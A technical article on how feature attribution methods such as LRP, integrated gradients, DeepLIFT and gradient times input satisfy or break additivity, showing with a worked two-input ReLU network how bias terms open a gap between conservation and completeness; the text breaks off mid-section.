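# The additivity (conservation) property of feature attribution, and how bias terms break it

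## What it means for attributions to add up

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a credit application, into a score. An attribution method gives each of these numbers, or features, a share of the score, called its attribution. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the score for this input and negative if it lowered it.

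Many attribution methods are additive, meaning that the shares they assign to input features add up to a number that anyone can compute directly from the model, without the method. Additivity is simple for some models. It is harder for neural networks, partly because researchers use two different totals that the shares should add up to, and partly because networks contain learned constants, called bias terms, that affect the output but belong to no input feature.

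### A network with two inputs

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each of them by a learned weight, sums the products and adds its bias term, which stays the same whatever the input is. (The word has nothing to do with unfairness here, or with statistical bias.) Most units then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with inputs a1, a2 and so on therefore computes

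ReLU(w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b)

where the w's are its weights and b is its bias. The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

y = 2·ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1)

It has two inputs and two hidden units, with biases of −1 and +1. The output unit adds twice the value of hidden unit 1 to the value of hidden unit 2, and has no bias or ReLU.

| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
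|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | 2·3 + 2 = 8 |
| (0, 0) | −1, which ReLU turns into 0 | 1 | 2·0 + 1 = 1 |

Explaining the prediction of 8 means deciding how much of it to credit to x1 = 2, how much to credit to x2 = 1, and what the two credits should add up to.

### Two totals

One answer is that they should come to 8. This is the total in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for image classifiers. LRP starts with the output score and passes it backward through the network, one layer at a time, under the name of relevance. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, states the principle plainly: the relevances in every layer sum to the prediction score. LRP's authors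 call this conservation. At the input layer it means

sum of the attributions = f(x)

where f is the network and x the input.

The other answer is 7, and it needs a reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline input x′, and they give a reason from ordinary reasoning about causes. When people blame an outcome on something, they compare what happened with what would have happened in its absence. A network has no built-in notion of an absent feature, so a chosen input has to stand in for it, such as a black image or an all-zero word vector. The attributions then account for the change from that input to the actual one:

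sum of the attributions = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. Their method, integrated gradients, moves the input in a straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the effect of each feature along the way. At every point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each feature's gradient times its total change from x′ to x. Integrating each feature's term along the line gives that feature's attribution. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′). On the example network with (0, 0) as the reference, the method gives 5 to x1 and 2 to x2, for a total of 7.

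*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), published the same year, calls the same equation summation-to-delta. Its method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on the reference input and passes those differences backward. The user chooses the reference. The paper uses all zeros for handwritten digits, because the background of the images is zero, and the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

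An older version of the idea comes from economics. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members has a property called efficiency, which means that the members' payoffs add up to what the whole group earns. Efficiency looks like conservation, with nothing subtracted, because the rule assumes that a group with no members earns nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the axioms behind attribution methods, states this assumption. A network, however, still outputs f(x′) when every feature is at its reference value. Fitting a network into Shapley's scheme therefore requires subtracting f(x′) first, and efficiency then becomes completeness. The survey also gives the form used in SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods, where the property is called local accuracy. This form keeps f(x′) as a separate offset, and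 the offset plus the attributions equals f(x). In the example, 1 + 7 = 8.

(A warning about vocabulary: in Shapley's theory "additivity" usually means something else, namely that the payoffs for two games played together are the sums of the payoffs for each. Sarpong and Commey list that as a separate axiom.)

### Where the gap comes from

Completeness and conservation require the scores to add up to the same total exactly when f(x′) = 0. Otherwise, no set of scores can satisfy both.

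With an all-zero reference, the two totals usually differ because of the biases. Without them, the example network becomes 2·ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Its output is 2·4 + 1 = 9 at (2, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so both totals are 9. The two totals also match in any other ReLU network without biases, however deep, because when a layer receives only zeros, its weighted sums are zero and ReLU passes zeros to the next layer.

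A gap can also arise without biases. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss an output that passes x1 + x2 through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so when x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, the output is almost exactly 1 but the contributions are 0.5 and 0. A network with biases has no gap if the user picks a reference where the output is zero. In the example, (−1, 0) is such a point, where both hidden units are zero, and the difference from the reference output is the full 8.

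f(0) is the biases' contribution to the output at the zero reference, which can differ from their contribution at the input being explained. At (0, 0), the bias of −1 has no effect because ReLU sets hidden unit 1 to zero, so the bias of +1 supplies the whole output. At (2, 1), both units are active, so the biases add 2·(−1) + 1 = −1 to the output. Subtracting f(0) = 1 therefore removes the biases' contribution at the reference, which here has the opposite sign from their contribution at the input.

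The two totals are equal in a purely linear model, but a bias separates them. Before its ReLU, hidden unit 1 computes x1 + 2x2 − 1. At (2, 1) each input contributes 2, so the obvious scores sum to 4. The expression equals 3 there, so the scores miss conservation by exactly the bias. But the expression equals −1 at (0, 0), and 3 − (−1) = 4, so the same scores satisfy completeness.

LRP's developers acknowledge this. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues write conservation with an "approximately equal" sign to allow for elements that no feature can account for, such as the bias of a linear model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also describes relevance as conserved except for the share absorbed by biases and by stabilizers, the small constants that LRP adds to denominators to avoid dividing by values near zero. Other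 authors can easily omit this qualification when they restate the property. It matters in practice because variants of LRP differ partly in how they treat the bias, according to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025).

### Why people want the property

Additivity puts the attributions in the units of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most when people use the score as a number, and not just to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. If such a model sets a premium of 900 dollars for one applicant and 600 for the reference applicant, complete attributions divide the 300-dollar difference among the features, and each attribution is an amount of money. A plain gradient instead gives the change in the output per unit of a feature. The gradient for age is in dollars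 per year and the gradient for debt is in dollars of premium per dollar of debt, so adding them makes no sense. Samek and colleagues also criticize gradients as explanations because, in a linear model, they are just the weights, which are the same for every applicant.

However, a fixed total makes a pixel's relevance depend on the size of its region. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial image classification, considers two classes with similar scores, one of which covers a much larger area of the image. Both classes have about the same total relevance, so each pixel of the larger region gets less, and the region may look dim in a heatmap simply because it is large.

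The choice of output matters for a similar reason. In Shrikumar and colleagues' sigmoid example, raising both inputs to 100 leaves the total at 0.5, and each input gets 0.25. The score for x1 halves although x1 has doubled. They therefore prefer to attribute the number that goes into the final sigmoid or softmax. Samek and colleagues also start LRP from the value before the softmax.

Programmers can also use the property to check their code. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a single pixel of a real image, but the attributions should sum to f(x) − f(x′), which takes only two runs of the network to compute. A gap between the sum and this target can come from a layer that the code handles wrongly or from a poor approximation. Software computes integrated gradients by adding up gradients at a limited number of points, typically between 20 and 300, and using too few leaves the sum above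 or below the target. Sundararajan and colleagues present completeness as a sanity check on the method's accounting.

People also want attributions to account for the whole prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate how attributions can fail to do this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score gives the only input no credit, even though that input raised the output from 0 to 1. Completeness rules this out because it requires the input's score to equal 1. People who audit models value having the whole prediction accounted for. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applies attribution methods to a simplified model of a chaotic system, recommends LRP for finding which variables a network relies on under different conditions, and cites conservation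 as the reason that LRP decomposes the prediction directly.

Additivity doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients assigns one half to each feature. With (1, 0), it assigns the whole total to x2. Both pairs of attributions add up to 1, as they should, but a correct sum doesn't by itself show that an explanation is good.

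### One axiom for three methods

Sarpong and Commey's recent survey, which tries to describe all these methods in common terms, shows how easily the two totals can be confused. It defines completeness as a sum equal to f(x) − f(x′). It defines conservation layer by layer, with f(x) at the top and a sum equal to f(x) at the bottom, and concludes that conservation implies completeness. On this account, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all satisfy one completeness axiom and differ in how they distribute the same total, f(x) − f(x′).

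That is correct for a ReLU network without biases and with an all-zero reference, but not for the example network. There, conservation requires the attributions to total 8 and completeness requires them to total 7, so one cannot imply the other.

One can defend the grouping by assuming that LRP has an unstated reference at which the output is zero. Samek and colleagues offer some support for this reading. They introduce attribution through a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby point, and they recommend a "root point" where the function is zero, so that the scores approximately add up to the full output. But then the three methods' scores have the same total only when DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also use a reference with zero output. In the example, (−1, 0) meets this condition, but the common all-zeros reference does not.

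The survey does account for biases elsewhere. It says that LRP with a stabilizer in every layer reduces to multiplying the gradient by the input only in networks without biases. It also discusses FullGrad, which gives biases their own scores, and notes that FullGrad's total is f(x) and therefore differs from f(x) − f(x′). The same is true of LRP's total, yet the survey's comparison table lists LRP as satisfying completeness without any conditions.

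*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* merges the totals in the opposite direction, describing a sum equal to the network's output as a central property of LRP and of "related methods such as Integrated Gradients". Sundararajan and colleagues allow that reading only when the output at the baseline is close to zero, and they advise developers to check that it is. The check takes little compute, and skipping it leads to false alarms. On the example network, a conserving LRP result sums to 1 more than f(x) − f(0), and integrated gradients sum to 1 less than f(x), so comparing either with the wrong total suggests a bug in a correct program.

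## Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies the output's gradient for each feature, ∂f/∂xi, by the value of that feature:

score of feature i = xi · ∂f/∂xi

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network yield all the scores. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves heatmaps of images. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a more principled reason to multiply. Suppose a linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts in two investments. The gradient (1.05, 10) shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into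 the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000. These contributions, each a gradient times its input, add up to the predicted total of 115,000 dollars.

In the example network, both hidden units are active at (2, 1), so the gradient is 2·1 + 1 = 3 for x1 and 2·2 − 1 = 3 for x2. The scores are 3·2 = 6 and 3·1 = 3. Their sum, 9, differs from both the output, 8, and the change from the all-zero reference, 7.

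### The identity with biases

As long as both hidden units stay active, the ReLUs do nothing and the example network simplifies to

y = 2(x1 + 2x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2 + 1) = 3x1 + 3x2 − 1

The scores 6 and 3 are the first two terms, and the last term is the biases' contribution of −2 + 1 = −1. The three terms sum to 8.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the same for every ReLU network:

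f(x) = Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi + Σ bk · ∂f/∂bk

The first sum runs over the input features and the second over all the biases in the network. To see why this holds, take an input at which no hidden unit's weighted sum is exactly zero. Each ReLU is then either on or off, and it stays that way for all inputs close enough to this one. A ReLU that is on multiplies its number by 1, and one that is off multiplies it by 0, so nearby the whole network consists of multiplications by constants and additions of biases. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) multiplies out the layers of a small network with two sets of biases, b1 and b2:

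y = ŵ·Ŵ3·Ŵ2·W1·x + ŵ·Ŵ3·Ŵ2·b1 + ŵ·Ŵ3·b2

The W's are the weights of each layer, and a hat means that the weights on connections from inactive units are set to zero. The factors in front of x, b1 and b2 are the output's gradients with respect to each of them.

The leak is the part of the output that is not attributed to any input feature. Here it is −1, but it can be the entire output, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Srinivas and Fleuret's identity still holds there, because it attributes the whole output of 1 to the constant 1 outside the ReLU and nothing to the bias inside it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, likewise associates saturated gradients with a large contribution from the biases.

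The total contribution of the biases is the output minus the sum of the scores, here 8 − 9 = −1. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, places the scores for each class in a row, with one extra column for all the biases together. The row for the example is (6, 3, −1). Armenta proves that, at almost every input, this row depends only on the function the network computes near that input, so two networks with different weights have the same row if they agree there. The function therefore determines the total leak but not how it is divided among individual biases, since a network with a single bias of −1 could also compute 3x1 + 3x2 − 1.

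A bias's contribution also does not measure the effect of removing it. At the input (0, 0.25), hidden unit 1 has a weighted sum of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it is off, and the output is 0.75. Removing the unit's bias would turn it on and raise the output to 1.75. But the identity gives this bias a contribution of 0, because a small change in the bias would not change the output.

### When the scores sum to the output

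A network without biases has no second sum, so its scores add up to f(x). A more general argument explains this and shows which other networks have the same property.

Multiply every input by a positive number t. In a network without biases, every weighted sum in the first layer becomes t times as large. ReLU preserves this factor, since ReLU(tz) = t·ReLU(z), and so does every later layer. The result is

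f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t > 0

Functions with this property are positively homogeneous of degree one, and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions does the rest. Differentiate both sides with respect to t. On the left, each input t·xi grows at the rate xi, so the chain rule gives the sum of xi times the partial derivative at tx. On the right, the derivative is f(x). At t = 1 this becomes

Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi = f(x)

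The converse also holds. If the scores sum to the output all along the ray from zero through x, then g(t) = f(tx) satisfies t·g′(t) = g(t), and the only solutions are multiples of t. Gradient times input therefore satisfies conservation at every input exactly when f is homogeneous.

The example network violates it, because doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) raises the output from 8 to 17, not 16. Without the biases, the same doubling raises the output from 9 to 18, and the scores at (2, 1), which are still 6 and 3, add up to the output of 9.

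Euler's theorem also yields the identity with biases. If the inputs and all the biases grow by the same factor, every number in the network grows by that factor too. For instance, with the input (4, 2) and biases of −2 and 2, the example network outputs 16. The output is homogeneous in the inputs and biases taken together, so the theorem gives both the sum over inputs and the sum over biases. Srinivas and Fleuret derive the identity by treating each bias as the weight of an additional input that always equals 1.

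Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of numbers, scales with its input because, for positive t, the larger of t·a and t·b is t times the larger of a and b. Armenta points out that max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b), so a network could do its pooling with ReLUs. Convolutions and average pooling are weighted sums, so they scale in the same way. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) concludes that input scores alone can completely decompose a class score in a ReLU network without biases, while other ReLU networks also need scores for the biases.

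### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh break additivity even in networks without biases, because they level off. Doubling a large input to either one barely changes the output. For example, suppose a network is a single tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. At x = 2, its output is 0.96 but its slope is only 0.07, so the input's score is 2 × 0.07 = 0.14. The network has no bias that could account for the missing 0.82. Sigmoid also breaks additivity at x = 0, where its output is 0.5 but the input's score is 0.

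The size of the gap depends on how far the unit's input is from the straight part of its curve. In one of Armenta's examples, a tanh unit receives an input of 0.105. The ratio of its output to its input is 0.9963 and its slope is 0.9891, so the score is less than one percent short of the unit's output.

An activation made of straight pieces can still leave a gap. Hard tanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips anything outside that range to the nearer limit. At an input of 2 it outputs 1 with a slope of 0, so the score is 0. The flat piece has a constant term that acts as a bias. According to a classical result that Armenta restates, the continuous activations that avoid the gap consist of two straight pieces that meet at the origin. These include ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative numbers) and the absolute value.

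Srinivas and Fleuret make their identity hold for other activations by defining the leftover constant, such as the 0.82 above, as an "implicit bias". This makes the sum correct by definition, but it attributes no more of the output to the inputs than before.

### Zero as a hidden reference

Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its reference, since multiplying by xi is the same as multiplying by xi − 0. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the example, the approximation follows the formula 3x1 + 3x2 − 1 from (2, 1) to (0, 0). Its value falls from 8 to −1, a drop of 9, which equals the sum of the scores. The real network outputs 1 at zero because hidden unit 1 switches off on the way, so the real drop is 7. If no unit had switched on or off between the two points, the scores would have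 satisfied completeness.

Gradient times input implicitly compares each feature with zero, so a feature whose value is zero always gets a score of zero, however strongly the output depends on it. This is convenient for DNA sequences, where the usual encoding has a 1 for the letter present at each position and a 0 for the other three, so the score at each position is the gradient for the letter present. It works less well for images, where a black pixel with a value of zero can also be evidence.

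An input's zero point is often only a convention. A network that takes a temperature in degrees Celsius can take it in kelvins instead, with the same predictions and gradients, if the biases of its first layer are adjusted. But 20 degrees Celsius is about 293 kelvins, so the temperature's score becomes nearly fifteen times as large.

In the example network, adding 1 to both inputs raises the weighted sum of hidden unit 1 by 3 and leaves that of hidden unit 2 unchanged. Lowering the bias of unit 1 from −1 to −4, while keeping that of unit 2 at 1, cancels this increase, so the new network has the same output and gradient at (3, 2) as the old one had at (2, 1).

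| Shift | Input | Biases | Output | Scores | Bias contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | −1 and 1 | 8 | (6, 3) | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | −4 and 1 | 8 | (9, 6) | −8 + 1 = −7 |
| (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | 3 and 2 | 8 | (0, 0) | 6 + 2 = 8 |

The gradient is (3, 3) in every row. In the first row, x1 gets twice the score of x2, and in the second, 1.5 times the score. In the last row, both inputs get a score of zero, although the network makes the same prediction from the same information. The identity with biases holds in every row, so it can't be used to choose between these explanations.

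### The input-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran this test on a trained network in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They proposed a requirement called input invariance, which says that a change to the inputs should not affect the explanation if it does not affect the model. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) later listed input invariance among the proposed properties of a valid saliency map in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*.

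Kindermans and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network with 1,024 units per layer for 10 epochs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then copied the network without retraining it and gave the copy the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. To compensate, they changed each first-layer bias in the copy from b to b − w·m, where w holds the unit's weights and m is the shift. The two networks make identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy. The researchers then compared the networks' heatmaps for the same digits.

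Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, as did guided backpropagation and PatternNet, two methods for finding the input patterns that excite a network's units. These methods depend on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift affects neither. Gradient times input gave different heatmaps. A fully white pixel in a pen stroke has the value 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, so its score drops to zero. The black background, which scored zero in the first network, can receive nonzero scores in the second.

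The methods that use a reference gave mixed results. Kindermans and colleagues tested integrated gradients with a reference of all zeros and with a black image (one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data). They also tested deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score backward relative to a reference point for each unit. This method is equivalent to a form of LRP when the reference point is zero, and becomes PatternAttribution when the point depends on how the inputs and outputs vary together in the data.

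In further trials, they replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard pattern and then with a hand-drawn cat. They calculated the cat shift from the scores they wanted one particular digit to have under gradient times input, dividing those scores by the gradient and subtracting the image. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard or cat |
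|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Unchanged | Changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero point (LRP) | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Every method that failed the cat test produced an explanation of a digit in which a cat was visible. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's heatmaps over many noisy copies of the input, gave the same result on the uniform shift test as the method it was applied to.

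Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the comparison between references was unfair. The black image takes the minimum value after the shift, so it moves with the data, while the zero reference stays fixed. Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5, moved the zero reference by the same amount, and recovered the original explanation.

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions after a patterned shift if the reference is shifted by the same pattern. Tan also writes that no reference can achieve this, which is true of references with the same value at every pixel but not in general. The method depends on x − x′ and on the gradients along the line between the two points. If both points move by m and the biases compensate, neither changes, whatever m looks like. Shifting the reference also works for gradient times input once the formula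 has an explicit reference, (xi − x′i)·∂f/∂xi. In the second row of the earlier table, the old zero point has become (1, 1). With that point as the reference, the scores are again 3·(3 − 1) = 6 and 3·(2 − 1) = 3.

The experiment shows only that the reference has to be in the same coordinates as the data, which doesn't rule out methods that use one. Kindermans and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that normalizing the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods, though they add that this wouldn't help with every possible transformation. Moving a reference along with the data also doesn't show that the reference was a good choice. The criticism still applies to gradient times input in its usual form, because the user has no reference to move, and whoever chose the encoding of the data also chose the reference, probably without thinking about it.

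### How far other methods can differ from it

The multiplication by the input may look like a crude shortcut that better methods leave behind. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that a large group of methods can't leave it behind entirely. Their result covers any method that satisfies completeness for a fixed reference x′ and has two other properties:

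- Sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.

If the model has continuous second derivatives, any such method satisfies

score of feature i = (xi − x′i)·∂f/∂xi + remainder

With x′ = 0, the first term is gradient times input. The proof uses a Taylor expansion to split the model into a constant, a linear term for each feature, and a nonlinear part R. By linearity, the method can score these pieces separately. The constant depends on no feature, so it contributes nothing. Each linear term depends on only one feature, so by sensitivity all other features score zero, and by completeness that feature receives the full change, which is its slope times xi − x′i. The remainder is the score the method assigns to R.

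Any two sets of scores differ by some remainder, so the formula is of little use unless the remainder is small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound its size by L·d·M/2 for inputs between 0 and 1. Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives), and L limits how much the scores can change when the model changes slightly. For a linear model, M is zero, so the remainder is too. They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to behave like an edge detector, may therefore carry over to every method with the three properties. They also consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive.

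The bound is loose for images, since even small ones have d in the hundreds or thousands. It also doesn't directly cover ReLU networks, which have no second derivative at their kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result by smoothing the network slightly and letting the smoothing shrink to zero. The decomposition can still hold, but M grows without limit as the smoothed kinks get sharper, so the bound stops restricting anything.

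In the example network, integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives 5 and 2, and gradient times input gives 6 and 3, so the remainder is −1 for each feature. All of it comes from the first quarter of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), where hidden unit 1 is still off and the gradient is (1, −1) instead of (3, 3). It lowers the sum of the scores from 9 to 7 and the score of x2 by a third. The remainder is much smaller in nearly linear networks. Ancona and colleagues found gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP equivalent on a very shallow network that classified film reviews by sentiment.

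## Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the output instead of differentiating it. At each layer, it splits every unit's relevance among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed to it.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints, without specifying an exact formula. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above, and the shares it passes down must add up to that relevance. Many rules satisfy these constraints, including bad ones. For a linear classifier, one could divide f(x) among the features in proportion to the absolute value of each feature's term. The shares would sum to f(x), but they would all have the same sign as f(x), so no feature could count as evidence against the prediction.

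### The basic rule

Suppose unit i has activation ai and a connection of weight wij to unit j. Its contribution to unit j is zij = ai·wij, and the weighted sum of unit j is zj = Σ zij + bj. The basic rule, which later work calls LRP-0, is

Ri = Σj (zij / zj) · Rj

In the example network at (2, 1), hidden unit 1 supplies 6 of the output of 8 and hidden unit 2 supplies the other 2, so these are their relevances. Their weighted sums are 3 and 2, and the rule divides the relevances as follows:

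| | From hidden unit 1 | From hidden unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (2/3)·6 = 4 | (2/2)·2 = 2 | 6 |
| x2 | (2/3)·6 = 4 | (−1/2)·2 = −1 | 3 |
| Bias | (−1/3)·6 = −2 | (1/2)·2 = 1 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The columns add up to the hidden units' relevances only because the table has a row for the biases. The two inputs alone receive a total relevance of 9.

### What LRP's developers write about biases

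Bach and colleagues give the size of the discrepancy. Under LRP-0, the inputs of unit j together receive

Rj · (1 − bj / zj)

so the bias absorbs relevance if it has the same sign as the weighted sum and injects relevance if it has the opposite sign. The inputs of hidden unit 1 receive 6·(1 + 1/3) = 8, which is 2 more than the unit had. Those of hidden unit 2 receive 2·(1 − 1/2) = 1.

These errors can cancel. If the output unit also doubled hidden unit 2, the output would be 10 and the input scores would be 8 and 2. These scores would sum to the output, although the biases would still receive relevance of −2 and +2.

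The 2015 paper treats biases inconsistently, so people can cite it for several different approaches. It introduces conservation as a required condition, then proposes LRP-0, which it describes as approximating that condition. Its first formula for dividing relevance in a network has no bias in the denominator, but the later formula for LRP-0 includes one. For a linear classifier with V features, the paper spreads the bias b evenly by adding b/V to each feature's score. It also mentions that one can redistribute a bias's relevance onto the unit's inputs "if necessary", but doesn't specify how.

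The later overview by Samek and colleagues is more explicit. It treats the bias as the weight of an extra unit, numbered 0, whose activation is always 1, and describes LRP-0 as "conservative (except for biases)". According to a footnote, the biases in each layer receive part of the relevance. But the chapter's main illustration is captioned as if no relevance is lost or added, so a reader who looks only at that figure would expect the input scores to sum to the output.

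Users of LRP sometimes omit the qualification. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents a linear model with a bias and identifies each feature's contribution as its weight times its value. It then introduces LRP as a generalization whose scores sum exactly to the output, although the contributions in the linear model sum to the output minus the bias.

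### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The scores of 6 and 3 match those from gradient times input. Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input give the same scores for every ReLU network if the bias stays in the denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016 by showing that the denominators cancel from one layer to the next.

One way to see this is to look at each unit's relevance per unit of activation, cj = Rj / aj. Substituting Rj = aj·cj and zij = ai·wij into LRP-0 gives

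Ri = ai · Σj wij · (aj / zj) · cj

and dividing by ai gives

ci = Σj wij · (aj / zj) · cj

The ratio aj / zj is 1 for an active ReLU, whose activation equals the weighted sum, and 0 for an inactive one. These are also the slopes of ReLU, so the last equation is identical to the chain rule for gradients. At the output, relevance equals activation, so c starts at 1, as the gradient does. Therefore, in every layer, c is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, and the relevance of an input feature is xi · ∂f/∂xi.

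In the example, c is 6/3 = 2 for hidden unit 1 and 2/2 = 1 for hidden unit 2, the same as their output weights. c is 3 for each input, the same as the gradient found earlier.

Shrikumar and colleagues' remark that LRP's conservation requires including the bias is right only if the bias counts as a receiver of relevance. If only input features count, including the bias breaks conservation.

The proof also addresses Bach and colleagues' concern that relevances can grow without limit when the divisor zj is close to zero. In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, the relevance of an active unit is zj·cj, so it shrinks along with zj and the quotient stays finite. Computing gradient times input gives the same scores without any division.

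The equivalence also means that LRP-0 shares the faults of gradient times input, including its dependence on where the zero point of the data lies. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image classifier. In deep networks the gradient varies erratically from one input to the next, which makes LRP-0's heatmaps noisy.

Studies that find LRP better than gradient times input must therefore be using other rules or other kinds of network. Samek and colleagues compared the two methods on a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes. For counting questions, LRP most often picked out "what", "how" and "many", while gradient times input picked out "things", "objects" and "the". They also thought LRP's image heatmaps looked better. But they used a positive-only rule for the image part of the model, and the part that read the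 question contained sigmoids, tanhs and multiplications, for which the equivalence doesn't hold.

### Other activations, and agreement with DeepLIFT

Ancona and colleagues extend the proof beyond ReLU. For any activation function g, the ratio aj / zj is g(zj) / zj, so LRP-0 amounts to backpropagation with this ratio in place of the slope of g. They assume that the stabilizer is small enough to ignore. (Their formula for the rule, read literally, adds the bias to the denominator once per input. Their proof adds it only once, which is correct.)

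In the previous section's tanh example, gradient times input gave x = 2 a score of only 0.14 for an output of 0.96. LRP-0 instead multiplies the input by the ratio of output to input, 0.96/2 = 0.48, so x gets a score of 2·0.48 = 0.96, the whole output.

Sigmoid behaves differently because its output at zero is 0.5, so the ratio of output to z grows without limit as z approaches zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a sigmoid unit with no bias. The weighted sum is 0.01, the output is about 0.5, and the scores are about 251.2 and −250.7. These scores still sum to the output, but they are not a sensible explanation of it. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0.

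The same ratio gives a condition for agreement with DeepLIFT. In place of the slope, DeepLIFT's basic rule uses the change in a unit's activation from its reference value, divided by the change in its weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP and this form of DeepLIFT give identical scores if

- the DeepLIFT reference is all zeros,
- the network has no biases, and
- every activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh are.

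Without biases, every unit's weighted sum and activation are zero when the reference input is zero, so subtracting the reference values in DeepLIFT changes nothing. Biases change these reference values. In the example network, LRP-0's input scores sum to 9 and DeepLIFT's must sum to 7, so the two methods can't agree.

### Four treatments of the bias

A programmer can keep the bias in the denominator, drop it, spread it over the inputs, or report it as a separate input.

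| Treatment | x1 | x2 | Sum of input scores | Shown for the biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the denominator | 6 | 3 | 9 | Nothing |
| Dropped from the denominator | 7 | 1 | 8 | Nothing |
| Spread evenly over the inputs | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 | Nothing |
| Kept as an extra input fixed at 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | −1 |

LRP-0, as described above, keeps the bias in the denominator. This is numerically safe in a ReLU network, but the input scores don't sum to the output, and the user isn't shown why. The gap can be large. If a unit's inputs contribute 0.1 and its bias 2.9, the inputs receive about 3% of the unit's relevance and the rest disappears from the heatmap.

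**Dropped from the denominator.** The rule becomes

Ri = Σj (zij / Σk zkj) · Rj

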